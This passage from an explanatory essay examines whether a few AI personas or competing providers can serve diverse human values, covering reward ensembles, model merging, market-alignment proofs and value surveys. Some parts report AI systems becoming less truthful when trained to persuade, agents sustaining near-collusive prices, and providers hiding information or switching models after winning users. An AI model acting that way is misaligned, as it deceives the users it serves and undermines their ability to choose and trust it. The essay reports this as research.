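Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed is at most proportional to 1 divided by the permitted squared error. The number of dimensions doesn't matter, for the same reason as with the approximate mixes in the previous section. If we pick *n* people at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error for a pair of answers is p(1 − p)/n, where *p* is the share of the population that prefers the first answer. This is never more than 1/(4n), so 25 functions are enough for a typical error of ten percentage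 points, and 100 for five.

In practice, far fewer functions may give a useful improvement. Halpern and colleagues trained groups of up to eight functions on four datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of answers. They added one function at a time, training each to correct the earlier ones' remaining errors.

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Raters per pair | Average size of the majority |
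|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 people | 84% |

On every dataset, two to four functions were enough to beat an ideal single function that always picks the majority's answer. The gains tapered off at around six functions.

This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a single function can only predict that everyone agrees. If 70% of people prefer A, it predicts 100%, and its squared error is 0.09. Two functions that disagree about everything, with equal weights, would predict an even split for every pair and would know nothing about people's preferences. If *m* is the majority's share, their advantage over the ideal single function is:

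**(1 − m)² − (m − 0.5)² = 0.75 − m**

This uninformative pair would therefore score higher than the majority on any dataset where the majority averages less than 75%, as it does on MultiPref and, narrowly, on HelpSteer2. The results on PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries are better evidence that the functions had learned something about how opinions divide, although PersonalLLM's raters weren't people.

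Calibration gives minorities more weight than a majority vote does. If 20% of people prefer an unpopular answer, functions with about 20% of the weight should prefer it too. But the functions can match the population's split on every question even if none of them agrees with any one person on every question. Suppose one dilemma sets honesty against loyalty and another sets freedom against safety. Half of people choose honesty and safety, and the other half choose loyalty and freedom. Two equally weighted personas, one that chooses honesty and freedom and one that chooses loyalty and safety, are perfectly calibrated, but each disagrees with every person on one of the two dilemmas.

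The method can't detect this because it uses only the share of raters who preferred each answer, not which raters preferred it. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many combinations of individual preferences can produce the same shares.

A calibrated group doesn't need extreme members, unlike a convex hull. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree with people unusually often, with only a limited loss of calibration. The theorem is of little use in a divided population, because it applies only to functions that disagree with people more than twice as often as the best single function does. On MultiPref, even the best function would disagree with raters 37% of the time, so a function would have to disagree with them at least 74% of the time for the theorem to apply.

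### Political parties as a real case

Voters in most elections also have to pick one option from a short list. In *Rethinking Duverger's Law* (1985), Taagepera and Grofman proposed a simple rule for how long the list tends to be:

**number of parties = number of issue dimensions + 1**

The rule concerns the *effective* number of parties, which gives large parties more weight. To calculate it, we square each party's share, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. Three parties with 40%, 40% and 20% of the seats count as 2.8 parties. Trinity College Dublin warns against treating this as the actual number, since a value of 3 can describe a system with three parties or one with 23. The rule is only a tendency. Taagepera and Grofman argue that the electoral system and the kind of divisions in a society interact to determine the outcome.

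If the rule is roughly right, most combinations of views have no party. Two issues with two sides each allow four combinations, but the rule predicts three parties. With six issues, there are 64 combinations and seven parties.

Western Europe has a well-studied gap of this kind. Many citizens are left-wing on economic issues and conservative on cultural ones (persona Y's corner of the map in the first section), but few parties are. *Could there be a new opportunity for liberal parties?*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, places most of the region's major liberal parties in the opposite corner, which combines free markets with liberal culture. Together with the conventional left and right, they fill three of the four corners, as the rule would predict for two dimensions.

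Many voters who are economically left-wing and culturally right-wing put economics first and prefer a party that is culturally more liberal than they are, though this depends on which issues concern them most. But where no viable party matches their views, Hillen and Steiner (2019) report in *Citizens with economically left-wing and culturally right-wing views vote less*, these citizens are less likely to vote, less satisfied with democracy and less trusting of political institutions.

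The three occupied corners could still be a Condorcet winning set, because a party at Y's corner would rule that out only if it attracted more than half of all voters. A developer who tested a list of personas only by majority vote could leave out the same people. Adding the missing option should be easier for a developer than for a party, because a persona doesn't have to win seats to be useful to a small group.

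## Can several models together serve a person whom none of them matches?

A short list of personas will leave many people without a close match. Some of these people's values fall between those of several personas, so a combination of personas might still serve them well.

Take a patient who cares equally about living longer and living comfortably. Persona A cares only about length of life, and persona B cares only about comfort. They score three treatments like this:

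| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Persona B | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Patient (average of A and B) | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Dozens of other treatments are worth 0 to everyone, and the patient can't tell any of the treatments apart without advice.

The patient would be best off with treatment 3, but A recommends treatment 1 and B recommends treatment 2. Following either persona, or tossing a coin between them, gives the patient 5 instead of the 6 from treatment 3. Yet the patient's values are exactly halfway between A's and B's, so they are inside the convex hull. As with Hugo in the first section, this helps only if something combines the personas. A developer can blend them directly, or competition between AI providers might have the same effect.

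### Blending rewards

The simplest blend averages the personas' scores and recommends the treatment with the highest average. With equal weights, that is treatment 3.

Averaging the personas' scores gives a different result from averaging their recommendations. Suppose each persona picks a treatment with a probability proportional to e^score. Ignoring the useless treatments, A picks treatment 1 about 98% of the time and treatment 3 about 2% of the time, and B does the same with treatments 2 and 3. Averaging these probabilities produces a blend that still picks treatment 3 only about 2% of the time, while averaging the scores and then converting them into probabilities raises that to 58%. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) lists a 2024 method, MOD, that combines language models in this second way, using the scores from which each model chooses its next word.

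The developer also has to know the patient's weights fairly precisely. If A's weight is *w*, the blended scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 6, so treatment 3 comes first only when *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. A developer who estimated *w* at 0.65 would recommend treatment 1, and the patient would do no better than with A alone. The scores must also be on a common scale. If A's scores were 100, 0 and 60, equal weights would produce 50, 5 and 33, and treatment 1 would again come first.

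Even perfect estimates don't help if the person's values aren't a weighted average. A patient who refuses any treatment that would leave them below a certain level of comfort, however much longer it would let them live, doesn't trade comfort against length of life at a fixed rate.

Some pairs of values don't need a blend. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how often two standards favour different answers. In one dataset of human ratings, correctness and helpfulness conflicted in about 3% of comparisons, and a single model could improve on both. Conciseness and helpfulness conflicted in 77%, and improving one generally meant giving up some of the other. These measurements didn't predict the results on a dataset that GPT-4 had rated, partly because the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers that distorted their scores.

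### Merging models

A developer could also train a new model on the patient's blended reward, but every new set of weights would need its own training run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheaper method:

1. Start with one model and train a separate copy of it on each reward.
2. Average the copies' *parameters*, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour, using weights that suit the user.
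3. Use the merged model, which costs no more to run than a single copy.

They tested this on a small language model, LLaMA-7b, with one reward for complete summaries and another for factual ones. Merging the two copies' weights in different proportions produced a range of trade-offs, which they compared with models trained directly on mixtures of the two rewards. They scored each method by how far its whole range fell short of the ideal, so lower is better. Direct training did better on news articles, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for merging, while merging did very slightly better on Reddit posts, scoring 1.176 against 1.186.

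Rame and colleagues also prove that if the merged models include all the best trade-offs among the training rewards, then for each user whose own reward is a weighted average of those rewards, some merge is ideal. A developer who knows the user's weights can merge the models with those weights. Otherwise, the developer can try several merges on sample tasks and keep the one that scores highest for the user, but this requires a way to score answers on the user's behalf.

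Later work shows that merging can miss the best trade-off. *Merge and Guide* (2025) gives an example in which a model has only two parameters, *x* and *y*:

**reward 1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²**

**reward 2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²**

Reward 1 is highest at (1, 1) and reward 2 at (3, −1). For a user who weights them equally, we can compare the average reward at several points:

| Method | Position | Average reward |
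|---|---|---|
| Equal merge of the two specialists | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Best possible merge, with 71% on the second specialist | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Direct training on the blended reward | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |

The user's weights are not the best merging weights here, because reward 2 is more sensitive to *y* than reward 1 is. Even the best merge misses the ideal point, which isn't on the line between the two specialists. *Merge and Guide* proposes merging models already trained on mixtures of rewards. If one model learns from a 60/40 mixture and the other from a 40/60 one, their midpoint scores almost exactly −2.60. But these models are less extreme than the specialists, so their merges cover a narrower range of users.

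Tsoi and Dönmez tested merging on a real trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models at several weightings, then merged them to try to match models trained directly at weightings in between. The table shows the average gaps between the merged and directly trained models, in points on the reward models that scored the answers.

| Method | Gap in helpfulness | Gap in harmlessness |
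|---|---|---|
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Merge of the two nearest of the six | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Merging models clearly beat picking the nearest one when measured on harmlessness, but not on helpfulness. Neither method reliably reproduced a directly trained model. The study covered only two objectives and trained each model once, so the exact gaps could change if it were repeated.

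Merging also depends on the copies staying similar. Rame and colleagues explain that the copies need a shared starting point, and that the theory supports merging best when training doesn't move them far from it. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that large differences between specialists can make the merged model do badly on every objective. A few personas have to be extreme to enclose a population that differs along several dimensions, and models that different may not merge well.

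### Market alignment

Merging requires access to every model's parameters, which rival companies are unlikely to share. Collina and colleagues study competition among AI providers that each pursue their own aims. This competition doesn't require access to the parameters, because the models aren't merged.

Their hull condition, market alignment, has a precise definition. Let *u* be the user's utility function and U₁, U₂ and so on be the providers' utility functions. The providers satisfy the condition with error ε if there are non-negative weights that sum to one, and a constant *c*, such that for every action the user could take and every situation they could be in:

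**|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε**

The constant raises or lowers every outcome equally, so it doesn't affect which outcome anyone prefers. If A and B are providers instead of personas, each has a weight of one half in the patient's market, and *c* and ε are both zero.

Collina and colleagues give the example of AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose two companies want patients to recover, but each also adds 2 points to its own drug's score. Averaging their scores equally gives each drug 1 extra point, a constant that doesn't affect the comparison. This works only if every relevant company takes part. If a third drug has no sponsor, it gets no extra points, and the best choice of *c* still leaves an error of half a point.

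The condition could also hold because developers all aim at the user's values and make independent mistakes that average out.

### How competition produces the compromise

The version of the game closest to choosing a persona has four steps:

1. Each provider commits to a model, meaning a fixed rule for how to respond in any conversation.
2. The user tests the models and chooses the one that would give them the best results on average.
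3. The user consults that model about a real decision and acts.
4. Every provider receives utility from the user's action, whether or not the user chose its model.

The providers are in *equilibrium* if none of them can gain by changing its own model while the others stay the same.

In the patient's market, suppose A's model recommends treatment 1 and B's recommends treatment 2. Both treatments are worth 5 to the patient, who happens to choose A, so B's utility is 0. Treatment 3 is worth 6 to the patient, so if B's model recommends it instead, the patient switches to B and B's utility rises to 6.

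B can do even better at first by recommending treatment 3 only occasionally and treatment 2 the rest of the time. If B recommends treatment 3 in 10% of cases, the patient gets 5.1 on average, which is better than A's offer, and B gets 9.6. But A, which now gets only 0.6, can win the patient back by recommending treatment 3 slightly more often than B. Each provider has a reason to keep recommending it more often than the other until both recommend it every time. Neither can then gain by recommending it less often, because the patient would use the other model.

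The patient gets at least 6 in every equilibrium. The patient's utility is the average of A's and B's, so if it is below 6, at least one provider is also getting less than 6. That provider would gain by always recommending treatment 3.

### Why the user loses at most 2ε

The general proof uses the same idea. Let *best* be the utility the user would get from a perfectly aligned model, and let *actual* be the utility they get in some equilibrium. If *actual* is at least as high as *best*, there is nothing to prove. If it is lower:

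1. Any provider could switch to the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer. The user would then choose it, since it is better for them than anything else on the market.
2. In equilibrium, no provider gains from this switch. Each provider's utility after switching would therefore be no higher than it is now.
3. The user would act in the same way whichever provider made the switch. We can therefore multiply each provider's utility by its weight and add the results. The weighted average after a switch is no higher than the weighted average now.
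4. By market alignment, the weighted average after a switch is at least *best* − c − ε. The weighted average now is at most *actual* − c + ε.
5. Therefore *best* − c − ε ≤ *actual* − c + ε. The constant cancels, which leaves:

**actual ≥ best − 2ε**

If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the market matches the user to within 0.05, the user loses at most 0.1.

Nobody has to know the weights, which is a major advantage over blending. But some provider has to know the user well enough to build them a better model, and the user has to recognise that it is better.

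Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who consults every model before each decision, as long as a perfectly aligned model could teach the user their best action. They also prove a version for people who don't always pick the best option, but its guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. With three possible actions, the proof requires about 900 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure, with 99% probability, that the user's estimate of each action's value is accurate to within 0.1. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

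In simulations of small markets with up to six providers, the user's utility never fell below the theory's bound, even in the worst equilibrium, and sometimes equaled it. In most cases, going from one provider to two made a large difference. Collina and colleagues also report that competition didn't always help when the market failed the hull condition.

### The prosecutor and the defence lawyer

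The providers have to react to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and both lawyers know the truth.

| | Convict the guilty | Convict the innocent | Acquit the guilty | Acquit the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prosecutor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence lawyer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

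The judge's utility is the sum of the lawyers' utilities, so the market is perfectly aligned (the weights sum to two here, which doesn't affect the result). A judge who knew the truth would always get a utility of 2.

Suppose each lawyer plans as if the judge will hear nobody else. Without any evidence, the judge would convict, because guilt is more likely than innocence. The prosecutor therefore says "guilty" every time, which gives the judge no information. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. A defendant the defence lawyer calls innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge, who acquits in a tie, lets them go.

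The judge hears both lawyers but learns only what the defence lawyer reveals. A third of defendants are innocent and go free, a third are guilty and go free, and a third are guilty and convicted. The judge's average utility is (2 + 1 + 2)/3, or 5/3. Convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer would also give 5/3, so hearing the two experts does not raise the judge's average utility.

This can't last if the lawyers notice each other. The prosecutor's average utility is 2/3, because only a third of defendants are both guilty and convicted. If the prosecutor told the truth, the judge would convict all the guilty defendants, which would double the prosecutor's utility to 4/3. The judge's utility would then be 2.

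Personas with fixed behaviour don't respond to each other, like the lawyers who ignore each other. Someone who consults a left-wing persona and a right-wing one may hear two selective accounts and not learn the facts that both leave out, even if the person's values are exactly halfway between theirs.

### One model for each user, or one for everyone

A provider usually has many users with different values. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* compares two ways of serving them. In the *personalised* game, each provider can offer every user a different model, as a chatbot provider could by using accounts and memory. In the *anonymous* game, each provider offers everyone the same model, as happens when anyone can download it.

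The theory now assumes that each provider's utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's utility is close to a non-negative combination of the parts that concern them. Under this condition, called *weak market alignment*, the guarantee still holds in the personalised game. The proof above can be applied to one user at a time, because a provider can improve its offer to one user without changing what anyone else receives. The benchmark is now a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the providers share.

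With many users, small errors in the first part of the condition can matter a great deal, because a user's possible loss includes the error multiplied by roughly the number of users, if each provider cares about them all equally. With a thousand users, an error of 0.001 could make the guarantee worthless. A provider that wants to maximise votes for a candidate fits the condition because each vote counts separately, but one that cares only about whether the candidate wins does not.

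In the anonymous game, users can end up with almost nothing. Suppose two rival firms can each pick one of 100 designs for a product or make nothing, and only one design works. Using the right design is worth 1 to a firm, making nothing is worth 0.02, and using a wrong design is worth 0. Both AI providers know the right design. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if firm 1 uses the right design and 2/3 if firm 2 makes nothing, and provider 2's preferences are the reverse.

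- **If both public models reveal nothing,** a random guess is worth only 0.01 to a firm, so both firms make no product. Each provider gets 2/3.
- **If provider 1 reveals the design,** both firms use it, and provider 1's utility falls to 1/3. Provider 2 would lose in the same way, so neither has a reason to speak.
- **If the providers can personalise,** provider 1 gains by telling only firm 1, and provider 2 gains by telling only firm 2. Both firms then get 1 instead of 0.02, while each provider ends up with 1/3.

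Even with public models, the bad outcome isn't inevitable. If both models revealed the design, neither provider could hide it alone, so revealing it is also an equilibrium. The paper shows only that competition doesn't rule out the bad outcome.

Public models do better if each provider's utility is a non-negative combination of its users' utilities, so that no provider benefits from a user's failure. Under this stronger condition, one public model can serve everyone if it can reveal everything the provider knows, since each user can apply their own values to the same facts. When a conversation can't convey that much, a provider can come close to personalisation by asking users at the start which type they are.

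The public guarantee can also fail when new users arrive. In one example, a provider gains a second user whom it wants to keep uninformed, so it stops sharing information and the first user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3. In the personalised game, existing users keep their guarantee when new users arrive.

These results only weakly support the idea that a few personas are enough. A few *providers* may be enough, but the general guarantee allows each provider to build a different model for every user. A short list of public personas is closer to the anonymous game. Such a list works best when people mainly need information, which is also when they least need personas with different values.

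### Do providers reach an equilibrium?

The theorems describe markets in equilibrium, which real companies may never reach. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games of this kind.

Providers may also avoid competing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) places the prices set by AI agents on a scale from 0, the competitive equilibrium, to 1, the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Under many conditions, prices stayed at 0.88 or above. Some ways of deploying the agents lowered prices to between 0.14 and 0.34, but never to 0.

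The two firms in the design example face a danger similar to price collusion. Their providers get 2/3 each if both stay silent and 1/3 each if both compete for users, so both providers would benefit from an unspoken agreement to stay silent. The patient is safer because A and B can't both gain from a worse treatment. If they took turns recommending their favourites, each would average 5 instead of 6.

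### Do providers keep their commitments?

The theory also assumes that a model stays the same after the user has chosen it. If B wins the patient by promising treatment 3 and then quietly changes its model to recommend treatment 2, B gets 10 and the patient gets 5.

Collina and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that training a new model is slow and expensive, and that models retain little between conversations. They expect it to become less realistic as AI agents remember more and change over time. A provider can also change a model's behaviour by editing its instructions, without retraining it, so commitment may already be weaker than we would expect from the cost of training.

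### Can users tell which model is best?

Perhaps the most demanding assumption is that users can evaluate the models correctly. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, study platforms that can exaggerate how well their products suit a user. If the user's AI agent takes the claims at face value, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect match, so the agent picks at random.

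The agent can protect the user by recording how much each platform has exaggerated and discounting its new claims accordingly. But the agent learns only about products the user has tried. Suppose 20 platforms all claim a perfect match. The user's old platform is worth 0.5, one new platform is worth 1, and the other 18 are worth nothing. Over the first ten choices, the user averages at most 0.15 per choice, compared with 0.5 from staying with the old platform.

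The number of choices needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Adding providers can therefore enlarge the convex hull but make the best model harder to find. In simulations based on Amazon data, discounting exaggerated claims helped, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

Competition may also reward models for being persuasive instead of accurate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Most measures of harmful behaviour rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In social media posts, one model's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, though the other's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

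El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people, who preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. Its rate of misrepresentation had risen from 2.3% to 2.6%, so the result shows that people can prefer a model that has become slightly less honest.

Shoppers at least find out whether a product is any good, but a patient who takes one treatment may never learn how the others would have turned out. The patient therefore can't easily tell whether a different model would have given better advice.

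## Do today's models span human values?

Competition between AI providers can help a user whose values are close to a weighted mix of the providers' values. Direct tests of whether real models meet this condition have had encouraging results. But when researchers compared models' everyday answers with the answers people prefer, more than half of the people had preferences outside the models' range.

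### Mixing a hundred personas

Collina and colleagues tested their hull condition by trying to match one "user" with a mix of 100 prompted personas. In the first test, the user and the personas scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset on a scale from 0 (definitely wrong) to 100 (definitely right). The second test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset.

The personas in each test were 100 rewordings of a single prompt. The film prompt, for example, told the model to rate films as an average viewer with common tastes. The researchers found the mix of personas that best matched the user on some of the scenarios or films, then measured its squared error on the rest.

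| | Moral scenarios | Films |
|---|---|---|
| The "user" | GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to judge as an everyday person | The average rating from real viewers |
| Cut in squared error, with any non-negative weights | 52% | 75% |
| Cut in squared error, with weights that sum to one | 52% | 71% |
| Personas with a non-zero weight, out of 100 | About 18 | About 26 |

The cuts are relative to the best single persona and measure squared error, so the typical error falls by less. A 52% cut in squared error makes the typical error about 31% smaller, and a 75% cut halves it.

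Neither test involved an individual person's values. In the ETHICS test, the same model played both the user and the personas, so the result shows only that a mix of answers to reworded prompts can come close to the answers to the original prompt. In the film test, averaging the ratings had already removed most of the differences between viewers.

The personas were also attempts to describe the same user. They therefore represent developers who aim at a user's values and miss in different ways, but not developers who aim at different values. Collina and colleagues also ran a test that started from six distinct prompts. For the moral scenarios, these were a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges actions by moral duties), a virtue ethicist, a legal analyst, a social justice advocate and an "everyday intuitionist". Mixes again beat the best single persona, although the everyday intuitionist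 closely resembles the simulated user.

A plain average of the personas did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single persona. If the personas had made independent errors, averaging 100 of them would have removed nearly all the error, so they must have shared many of their mistakes. The weights were therefore essential, and a developer can't estimate them without a record of the user's judgements.

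### Real survey respondents

The third test did involve individuals. It used OpinionQA, which combines people's answers to Pew Research Center surveys with the answers of nine language models, all from 2023 or earlier. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 respondents from each survey and fitted a mix of the models to each person. The best mix had a lower squared error than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

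Some of this improvement could come from hedging. Suppose every question has two options, and one model always gives the first option 100% while another always gives the second 100%. If a respondent chooses each option half the time, each model is wrong on half the questions. A wrong answer is off by 1 on both options, for a squared error of 2, so each model averages 1. An even mix of the two models gives each option 50%, for a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on every question. The mix has half the error but contains no information about the respondent.

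The fitted mixes typically matched or beat a plain average of the models, which also spreads probability across answers, so they probably captured something about individuals. A clearer test would be to count how often respondents gave the answer their mix rated most likely.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* repeats the test with demographic groups. A group's utility for an answer is the share of its members who chose it. Mixes of models again fitted better than single models, and each extra model helped less than the one before. Among ideological groups, "very conservative" Americans were consistently the hardest to match. Among religious groups, the matches for Mormons and Jews depended heavily on particular models, so a small group could lose its match if one model left the market.

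Group averages, like country averages, are easier to match than individuals. The theorems also require a limit on the worst error, but these tests measured average error. If a mix is off by 0.02 on 99 questions and by 0.5 on one, its root mean squared error is only about 0.05, but ε, the worst error, is 0.5. The guarantee that the user loses at most 2ε is then worthless, because utilities run from 0 to 1 and no loss can exceed 1. The researchers acknowledge that a small average error is necessary but not sufficient.

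The guarantee for public models, which treat every user alike, is weaker still. The possible loss is 2ε times a factor that is large when no provider gives much weight to a particular group. With only one provider, the factor for the worst-served ideological group was about 7 for the best model and over 10,000 for the worst. Even with a factor of 7, an error of ε = 0.05 allows a loss of up to 0.7. Adding one or two more models reduced the factor sharply.

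### Everyday answers from 21 models

A user who opens a chatbot gets its default behaviour, not a fitted mix. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the default answers of 21 models with the preferences of 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. For most requests, three of the answers differed along one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map. For example, one might be traditional, one secular and one balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer. A person's score on an axis ran from 0, if they always chose the traditional or survival answer, to 1, if they always chose the secular or self-expression one.

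The 21 models answered the same requests in their own words, and GPT-4o judged where each response fell relative to the balanced answer. People's scores centred on the middle of the map and spread into all four corners. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the secular, self-expressive corner.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models matched only 41% of people's scores. They counted a person as matched if that person scored at or above the lowest-scoring model on each of the two axes. This is generous, because it includes people who are more secular than every model. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one axis. A weighted average of the models' scores can't be lower than the lowest of those scores, so none of these people can be in the models' convex hull, whatever weights a developer chooses.

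Noise probably inflates the 59%. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two axes, or about seven per axis if split evenly. Someone who picked at random among the three written answers could easily score 0.35 or 0.65. The models answered every request, so their scores were steadier. But noise can't explain why the models cluster in one corner when the average person is near the middle.

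The models' tilt also varied by language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The models can therefore express these values, though they rarely do so by default in English.

### Why similar answers hide preferences

People's choices can't reveal a value on which the available answers don't differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. In the Bradley–Terry model, faith affects the choice between answers A and B only through this product:

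**weight on faith × (A's faith score − B's faith score)**

If both answers are secular, the difference between them is zero, so the product is zero whether the person is devout or an atheist. More choices between secular answers wouldn't help.

When models wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival one, on average. These figures rose to 60% and 53% when each model was asked to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", with no values named. If every independent answer is equally likely to be traditional, 15% of sets corresponds to about 4% of answers. A developer would then need about 23 independent answers to have a 60% chance of getting a traditional one.

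The difference mattered in training. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models to favour each end of the two axes, using prompts from PRISM, the dataset behind several of the reward-function studies. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the versions without fine-tuning about as often as chance. With deliberately diverse answers from a single model, they won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn the values from such data, but it doesn't show whether people would like the trained models.

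These results cast doubt on the earlier estimate that 12 base functions are enough for PRISM, because the answers in PRISM may rarely differ on religion or security. Zhang and colleagues have since collected 233,319 comparisons between deliberately diverse answers, made by 3,603 people. A count based on this dataset would be better evidence of how many dimensions human values have.

### How alike are the models?

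Adding models enlarges the hull only if they differ from the ones already in it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the values of ten models with those of 47 people, using one of Schwartz's questionnaires. Gemini's profile had an average correlation of 0.70 with the other models' profiles, and every other pair of models correlated above 0.85. Correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so some pairs had nearly opposite priorities.

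Similarity also limits how much mixing can help when models aim at the same target and miss. If their errors are equally large and every pair of models has errors that correlate at *r*, an equal mix of *n* models keeps this share of a single model's squared error:

**share remaining = r + (1 − r) / n**

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured these correlations for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. They averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models' forecasts leaves 85% of a single model's squared error, and adding more equally correlated models could not reduce it below 77%. Averaging three people's forecasts would leave only 47% if their errors correlated at 0.2.

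In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 models answered the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which could explain part of this. But more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so models' errors may become more alike as they improve. Models could still be less alike on questions of value, since forecasts and exam questions have correct answers.

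Evidence from open-ended requests is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer each of 100 requests 50 times. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Some similarity beyond this baseline remained, but nobody has measured how similar people's answers would be. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 80.5% of the models' metaphors for time compared it to a river, which is also a very old human metaphor.

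### Can prompting create the missing personas?

If a single request for diversity produces traditional answers, a developer might need only one model and a good set of prompts. Prompts can change what a model chooses. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave the model Gemma-3-27B several personas and recorded which of two tasks each preferred. An "evil" persona's preferences were almost unrelated to the default assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15.

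The personas partly shared a way of representing preferences inside the model. Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that tracked the default assistant's preferences. When a persona chose between two tasks, they could raise the chance that it chose the first from about 5% to 95% by strengthening the pattern for that task and weakening it for the other. This worked for every persona they tried. But personas that share this representation can still prefer different things.

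Writing prompts that match real people is harder. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn some of a person's past ratings into a short description of the values behind them. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, used the description to predict the person's remaining ratings.

They measured how much of the useful information the description kept. For example, suppose the prediction error is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with all the past ratings and 0.86 with the description. The past ratings reduce the error by 0.20 and the description reduces it by 0.14, so the description keeps 70% of the useful information. On all four of their large datasets, the best descriptions kept more than 70%.

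The researchers then replaced the individual descriptions with a short list and assigned each person the description that best predicted their past ratings. Two descriptions kept 60% of the information in ratings of toxic chatbot conversations and 51% in Americans' political opinions. Eight descriptions predicted ratings roughly as well as a separate description for everyone. This is some of the best evidence that a few personas could be enough, at least for reproducing what individual descriptions capture.

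The short lists did much worse on hate speech and on a dataset of moral judgements that draws on over 4,000 values. Sorensen and colleagues can't tell whether their method missed the best groups or whether these disagreements have more dimensions. Of the four datasets, the moral judgements are the closest to the advice that personas would give, so the weaker result on them matters more for this question.

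### Prompted personas are too typical

Models also have trouble portraying people whose views don't fit the usual pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that models were 9.7% less steerable towards personas with unusual combinations of traits. That study used older models, but newer ones have a related problem.

For *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 prompts, each from the values, country and other attributes of a real respondent to the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini then answered 15 attitude questions as those people. The models' answers correlated with the real respondents' at only 0.28 and 0.26. Differences linked to the attributes in the prompt were 2.4 to 3.2 times as large in the models' answers as in the respondents' own, so the models exaggerated how much a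 person's background and values reveal about their opinions.

To compare the variety of the answers, Suchecki and Florès used a measure based on eigenvalues:

**effective dimensions = (sum of eigenvalues)² / sum of squared eigenvalues**

People's answers to 15 questions had 9.7 effective dimensions, compared with 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5 mini. The measure ranges from 1, if answers to all the questions are perfectly correlated, to 15, if they are unrelated. Random errors in people's answers raise the human figure, so the real gap is probably smaller. Asking the models again added little variety to their answers.

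*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests whether simulated people form a good cover of real ones. It takes the distance within which 95% of real people have a simulated neighbour and divides that by the distance within which 95% have another real person as a neighbour. A result above 1 means the simulated people leave gaps. Suchecki and Florès report that all six models left gaps on two US surveys. The models also did worse than a method that picks each answer at random, in proportion to how many real people gave it. This method combines opinions freely, which probably helps it land near unusual people.

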